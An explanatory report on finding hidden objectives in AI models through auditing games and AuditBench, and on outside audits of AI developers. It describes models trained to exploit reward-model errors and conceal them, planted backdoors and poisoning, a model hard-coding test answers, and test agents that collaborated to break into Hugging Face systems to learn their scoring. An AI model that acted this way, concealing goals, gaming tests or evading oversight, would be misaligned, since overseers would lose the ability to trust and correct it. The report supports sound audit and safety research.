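Of the four teams that investigated the model, three had its weights and a sample of the training data, and the fourth could only send prompts and read replies. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented errors.

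| Team | Access | How it made the discovery | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Conversations with the model, then autoencoder features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no autoencoders | Conversations with the model, then keyword searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
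| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Did not make it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, whereas the other teams listed nearly all of them. This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appears, because Team 3 never used the weights. It noticed that the model's replies sometimes mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a suspicious invented name led it to the documents. Team 3 therefore succeeded with black-box use of the model and access to the training data.

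In practice, Team 4 differed from Team 3 mainly in not having the data. The teams also differed in size, and only Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic, so four teams are too few to tell how much each factor mattered. Team 4 could have won in principle, because the model would describe the invented Oxford study in detail if asked about it by name. But without the data, the team had too many possible explanations to check.

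The documents were also fairly common, accounting for about 450 of the 4.5 million sequences the teams received, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would have had about a 63% chance of containing at least one, compared with 1% for the poisoned documents in the earlier example.

### Could a text search have replaced the autoencoder?

A single researcher on Team 1 succeeded in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features were active. After inspecting nearly 200 of them, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the documents about reward models.

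Marks and colleagues later tried semantic search, a much simpler method, on the same sentence. It uses a small language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its subject, then ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to those of a query. One of the invented documents came 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so the auditors could have found the documents without looking inside it. The autoencoder, too, may have mainly matched one text about AI behaviour with another.

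In another case, Marks and colleagues gave the autoencoder a conversation in which the model had added chocolate to a recipe. The features for reward model errors were active, while a semantic search for such examples usually failed. They also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the network might store information about how to behave. Only 83 features were active there in more than 90% of ordinary conversations, few enough for an auditor to read through easily, and two of them concerned the invented errors.

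But the researchers already knew the answer when they made these comparisons, and they thought to examine the marker only after seeing one of the features active there. They conclude that interpretability can add value in principle, but that more games with auditors who don't already know the answer are needed to show whether it does in practice.

The researchers describe several other limitations. The training data stated the hidden objective outright, which real training data may never do, and this probably made both the searches and the autoencoder more effective. The invented documents were also next to each other in the data, so a team that found one found several. However, the researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, which may have made the game unrealistically hard.

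Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Simple black-box methods failed on it, including two that had revealed the secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original. But an autoencoder that someone else had trained on the unmodified Llama had a feature that became active when the model exploited an error. This is encouraging because an auditor could use such a tool without training it on the suspicious data. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, though, and no team tried to solve the game with it, so the researchers don't know whether it would have helped.

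### Replacing the human auditors with software

An automated agent can start the same game afresh as often as researchers like, whereas human auditors know the answer after playing once. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the reward model game in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. At a 13% success rate, four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from trying more often.

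Both the interpretability tools and semantic search were important to the agent's success. This matches the human teams' experience but is not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also produced many worrying transcripts that a person then had to review. Anthropic used its agents to test Claude Opus 4 before release, and they found several behaviours that the model's system card describes, such as a tendency for long conversations to drift into spiritual language. Nobody can say what share of a real model's problems the agents found, because there is no complete list of those problems.

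### AuditBench

A test with one planted objective provides limited evidence about a whole set of tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 test models built from Llama 3.3, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

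The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it submitted up to ten predictions, and another language model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. The figures below come from the paper's current revision and are averages across all the models tested.

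| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they don't look at the model's internals. One is text completion, in which the model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering a user. It hardly helped when the agent had to think of the texts itself, but it worked well when a second language model wrote a varied set and returned all the results together.

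White-box tools gave small gains on some models and none on others. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles and one type of steering vector worked best of the five. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

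Some individual results were much better than these averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the default agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs. The agent succeeded in 8 runs with an autoencoder, which showed active features about AI governance, but in 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either of two black-box tools.

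The success rates also overstate the agent's usefulness, because a run counts as a success if just one prediction in ten is right. An auditor might therefore have to investigate nine false leads. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. No tool beat plain chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance.

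### When a good tool doesn't help

Before giving the agent a tool, Sheshadri and colleagues could test the tool alone by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this test but gave the agent little help. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

The agent often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never called it.

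The tool could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Transcripts from Petri, an automated program that tests models in difficult scenarios, caused a similar problem. Agents that read its summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and the overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

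In other runs the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote code that merely returned the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Because of this gap, an audit may miss a defect even when its tools can detect it. A human expert or a more capable agent might have understood the programming clue at once. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026, so AuditBench probably underestimates what a well-equipped auditor could do with the white-box tools.

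### Do the two studies disagree?

The fastest team in the 2025 game used a sparse autoencoder, but autoencoders barely helped in AuditBench. Differences in what the auditors had to work with help explain the contrasting results.

The game's autoencoders had learned their features from data that included the invented documents, and the teams could look up which documents activated a feature. AuditBench used a ready-made autoencoder for the original Llama and gave the agent no training data to search. The agent had to work out from a list of active features what hidden behaviour the model might have, which is much harder than recognising a strange document about reward models.

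The auditors also differed. Anthropic's researchers could follow up a hunch for hours, while the AuditBench agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. The agent that Anthropic tested on the original game did have both data search and interpretability tools, and both were useful.

The two studies agree more about black-box methods than their headline results suggest. Team 3 made progress by drawing hundreds of samples from the model, and the best AuditBench tools also collected many samples. Team 4's failure shows that black-box work can fail even when capable people have plenty of time, which is compatible with a 58% success rate across much more varied models. Neither study found that seeing the activations was enough by itself.

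For the bank's auditor, access to the training data would come first, then a large and varied set of prompts, then white-box tools. That order rests mainly on one game with four teams and one benchmark built on a single base model, so she should be ready to revise it. The data would also help her less if she were looking for poisoning, because of how researchers plant defects.

### How planted defects differ from real ones

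Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that each of their models learned one behaviour in a short, separate round of fine-tuning. They cite Julian Minder and others, who found that such training changes a small part of a network's activations in ways researchers can readily interpret. A fault that developed gradually from millions of ordinary examples might be more spread out and harder to find. But the models were also trained to conceal their behaviour, which could make it harder to find than a real fault that nothing hides.

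Planted defects are more realistic for data poisoning than for accidental faults, because attackers plant real backdoors too. But an attacker wouldn't include documents explaining the backdoor. In the reward model game, a search for "reward model" would have led straight to such documents. If an attacker had used Phantom Transfer, no search term would have found the poisoned answers. The large advantage that access to the data gave in 2025 could then almost disappear. White-box tools might become more important, but none of these studies tested them on that kind of poison.

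The bank's main worry, an instruction planted in an invoice, is a different kind of problem. It exploits the model's general tendency to follow instructions, which the bank needs, so there is no hidden objective for the tools to find. AuditBench measures whether an agent can name a behaviour, and naming this one would be trivial. The auditor needs to know how often the model follows suppliers' instructions and what wording makes it do so.

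One AuditBench model is closer to the bank's situation. It gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. A backdoor that favoured one supplier would look much the same. The default agent rarely identified this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. The tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same weakness, a model's tendency to reproduce the text from which it learned the hidden behaviour. An auditor may be able to exploit this without seeing the weights, but only if the host's service lets her prompt the model with something other than an ordinary user's message.

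## How much assurance do outside audits of AI developers give?

The bank's auditor can't inspect the host's training data or weights, but she might rely on somebody who can. Banks routinely lend money based on company accounts checked by auditors they have never met. Outside audits of AI developers currently give much weaker assurance than financial audits do. They can catch glaring faults, and sometimes carelessness, in the parts of a company that the auditors examine, but they can seldom rule out that the company hid something. The agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 don't cover the bank's question about invoices.

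### Governance, models and applications

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides audits into three kinds. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including its procedures, its quality control and who is responsible for what. A model audit tests what the model can and can't do, after its initial training but before anyone builds it into a product. An application audit examines a product that uses the model, and continues for as long as people use the product.

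The host would undergo the governance and model audits, and the bank's auditor is already doing the application audit. Mökander and colleagues argue that all three are necessary but give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. For example, if the bank's auditor found a style of invoice that misleads the assistant, a model auditor could check whether it still misleads the next version, and a governance auditor could ask why the host's own tests missed it.

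Mökander and colleagues assign the collection and preparation of training data to the governance audit, because it is part of how a company develops software. But bad data also affect the model's behaviour, so a model auditor may have to review the data too. If the two auditors don't coordinate, each could assume that the other has reviewed the data.

Mökander and colleagues argue that some risks, such as those from the sourcing of training data, are easier to manage before a model is built into an application. This is their reply to the objection that only applications need auditing, since the harm a model does depends on how people use it. Poisoning supports their argument, because the bank can limit what a poisoned model can do but cannot find out who supplied the data. They also concede that people disagree about what counts as harm or fairness, so no audit can certify a system as ethical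 in a universal sense. That disagreement matters less for security, because people agree that leaking an account number is harmful.

Their proposal covers what to audit, when, and against which criteria, but deliberately leaves out who should audit and how to make a company act on the results. Most of the arguments in 2026 have been about who audits and who sets the terms.

### Why published information is not enough

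*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, takes up those questions for the developers of the most capable models. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that do this kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it. (Not every author endorses every claim.)

One of the paper's reasons for not relying on public transparency is that some facts should stay private, such as details that would help people defeat a safeguard. Published test results also often omit the test conditions, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies may use some models only internally, where outsiders can't test them. Most readers also lack the expertise to interpret the facts they do get.

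An audit addresses these problems by having the public trust the auditor instead of the company, but the auditor may be no more trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

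Governments could also do the audits themselves. The paper argues against relying mainly on government auditors, because most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and because private auditors would spread power over AI more widely. However, some of its best evidence that outside testing works comes from tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

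### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An audit can be correct about the model it examined and still mislead the bank about its risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen.

Auditors may examine a developer's flagship model while the bank rents a cheaper variant with weaker safeguards. The host may also add a tool to the audited model or loosen a filter around it. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when an agent program chains its outputs into a long series of actions. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. According to the paper, thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

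To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing. If a company owned 100,000 chips but its records accounted for the work of only 80,000, the auditors would ask whether the other 20,000 had been used for an undisclosed training run.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

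Auditors can't examine everything in every audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and output probabilities of several versions, company statements about training, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
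| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, part of the training data, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, detailed logs, any process or decision, all relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
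| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, samples of hardware and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when a determined company with great resources tries to cheat, and the paper compares it to verifying arms control treaties.

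An assurance level describes how strong the evidence for an audit's conclusions is, so auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for any developer whose models are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. Their estimated dates look optimistic given the paper's judgement that today AAL-3 is at least very difficult and AAL-4 is infeasible.

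The assurance levels are based mainly on experience in other industries, such as finance and aviation. They would be more convincing if somebody planted faults in a company's records and models, as researchers do in auditing games, and measured how many more faults an AAL-2 team found than an AAL-1 team.

### A claim about training data at each level

Suppose the host claims that each of its one million fine-tuning examples came from a supplier it had approved and that nobody altered any of them afterwards.

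At AAL-1, the auditors would get the host's written statement about its training process and could interview a few key people. They could report little more than that the host made this statement and that they found nothing to contradict it.

At AAL-2, auditors would also get part of the data. If they drew 3,000 examples at random from the full set and traced every one to an approved supplier, the 3/n rule would put the share of untraceable examples at no more than about 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 untraceable examples, and in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If the host chose which part of the data to hand over, the sample wouldn't be random and the 3/n rule wouldn't apply.

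At AAL-3, the auditors would have all the data and cryptographic records of where it came from. A program could compare each of the million examples with its supplier's signed copy, assuming the suppliers kept such copies. This would strongly support the claim. AAL-4 would add protection against a host that had forged its own records.

However, the claim covers only where the data came from. If an employee of an approved supplier had planted 90 poisoned examples, even an AAL-4 audit would confirm the claim.

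### How long a conclusion stays valid

Auditors of AI developers have the same problem as the bank's auditor, who had to date her findings because the assistant kept changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessments in December 2025 were still one-off, and that companies frequently updated their systems without letting the assessors look again.

The paper proposes matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the public service, and raise an alert when they moved outside the limits the auditors had approved. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held.

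That would help the bank a great deal, because if the host loosened a filter, the bank could learn the same day that the audit no longer applied. Monitoring wouldn't show whether the change made the assistant less secure, so somebody would still have to test it again.

At AAL-2, auditors would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the model they tested and the model the public uses, to check that the two are the same. This partly addresses the worry that a host could give its auditors one model and its customers another.

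Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that some evaluators want to start before a model is finished. They argue that a review at the end of development can miss behaviour that appears during training or when a company uses the model internally. This is one reason for putting evaluators inside the companies.

### What outsiders found out about the Hugging Face incident

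In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

They established a lot in that time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

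Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours. Three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days, although the investigators could have done some of the work elsewhere. They therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say have considerably worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

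This weakens some findings more than others. A simple program can recount the messages, so the numbers are fairly reliable if the logs are complete. The conclusion about the attack's purpose depends on interpreting what the agents wrote, so poor judgement would affect it most.

Unlike most auditors, the investigators also knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when. An auditor looking for poisoned data would know neither. So the investigation is good evidence that a small team can reconstruct a known incident from a company's records, but little evidence of whether the same team would have noticed an unreported problem.

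### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the company's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot that followed. Depending on the task, the four assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

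Most of the work concerns alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The insides of networks during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
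| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |

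Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to test, but a sample of clean records can't prove that models never attempted subversion during internal use.

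UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, and will be able to query models saved partway through training. This is more access than AAL-1 offers, but the pilot falls short of AAL-2 in other respects, because OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance which claims, models and periods the assessment covers. An AAL-3 auditor could investigate a suspicion anywhere in the company.

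None of the four is assigned to check who supplied the training data, whether thieves could copy the weights, or how often the model obeys instructions hidden in documents. Apollo might find poisoned data by accident. Mowshowitz adds that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Under Mökander and colleagues' definitions, the pilot is mostly model auditing and includes very little governance auditing, although Transluce's work planned for 2027 would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

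Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

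Anthropic gives METR more access than it gives its other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which Anthropic compares to regulators stationing permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its examiners to leave.

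Outside evaluators can also create security risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two testing partners in which misconfigured tests let its models act beyond the intended boundaries.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can publish

An auditor with excellent access may still soften its findings if the company controls its income. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow a developer to pay for its own audit at the lower levels if the auditor has enough other income, but not at AAL-3. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier terms compensated assessors with money or subsidised computing, and the company said that payment never depended on how favourable the results were. That rule prevents a direct bribe, but assessors may still favour the company in the hope of being hired again.

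Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an independent auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider can't get much assurance from findings meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

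Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. Allowing time for repairs is normal in computer security. Letting a company choose the areas is more of a problem, because it can leave out a weakness it doesn't want examined without making anything in the auditors' report false.

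A company can also limit what assessors do within a topic. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how much harm a criminal could do with it by fine-tuning a version to be as dangerous as possible. Repeating the test would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but its conclusions still depend on the company's own data.

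The two companies' publication terms differ sharply. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how they affect its report. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

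These rules should prevent OpenAI from hiding a bad result. But readers could still get a conclusion they have no way to check. The bank would then have to trust Apollo, as it now has to trust the host.

Access to employees has drawn the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In a copy of the story on HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

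### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which intensified the dispute over employees. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

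The three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from what Altman promised, and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

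Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's account is about whether three people broke its rules on confidential information, while the researchers' criticism is that those rules keep outsiders from seeing enough. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Whether or not they were fair, an employee who isn't sure which disclosures are allowed has good reason to say nothing, so auditors lose a source that logs can't replace. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for whistleblowers partly because they can reveal that a company has withheld something.

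### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Both companies link their new programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

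California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess their models, but it doesn't require an audit. The European Union's code of practice calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the code and the laws of California and New York fully cover information security. But covering a risk is a much weaker requirement than having an outsider check how well a company manages it.

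A court can demand more than these agreements allow. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations that OpenAI will have the chance to answer. In a lawsuit, though, the company can't choose which claims the other side investigates, and a judge can order it to hand over documents that an evaluator could only request. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

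Customers can ask for an audit before they sign a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to make audits a condition of buying AI systems, especially for defence and health care. The bank could do the same on a smaller scale by asking its host for the scope, assurance level and expiry conditions of its latest outside audit, and for notice when a conclusion lapses. One bank may not have enough bargaining power to get this, but a government that buys for whole departments might.
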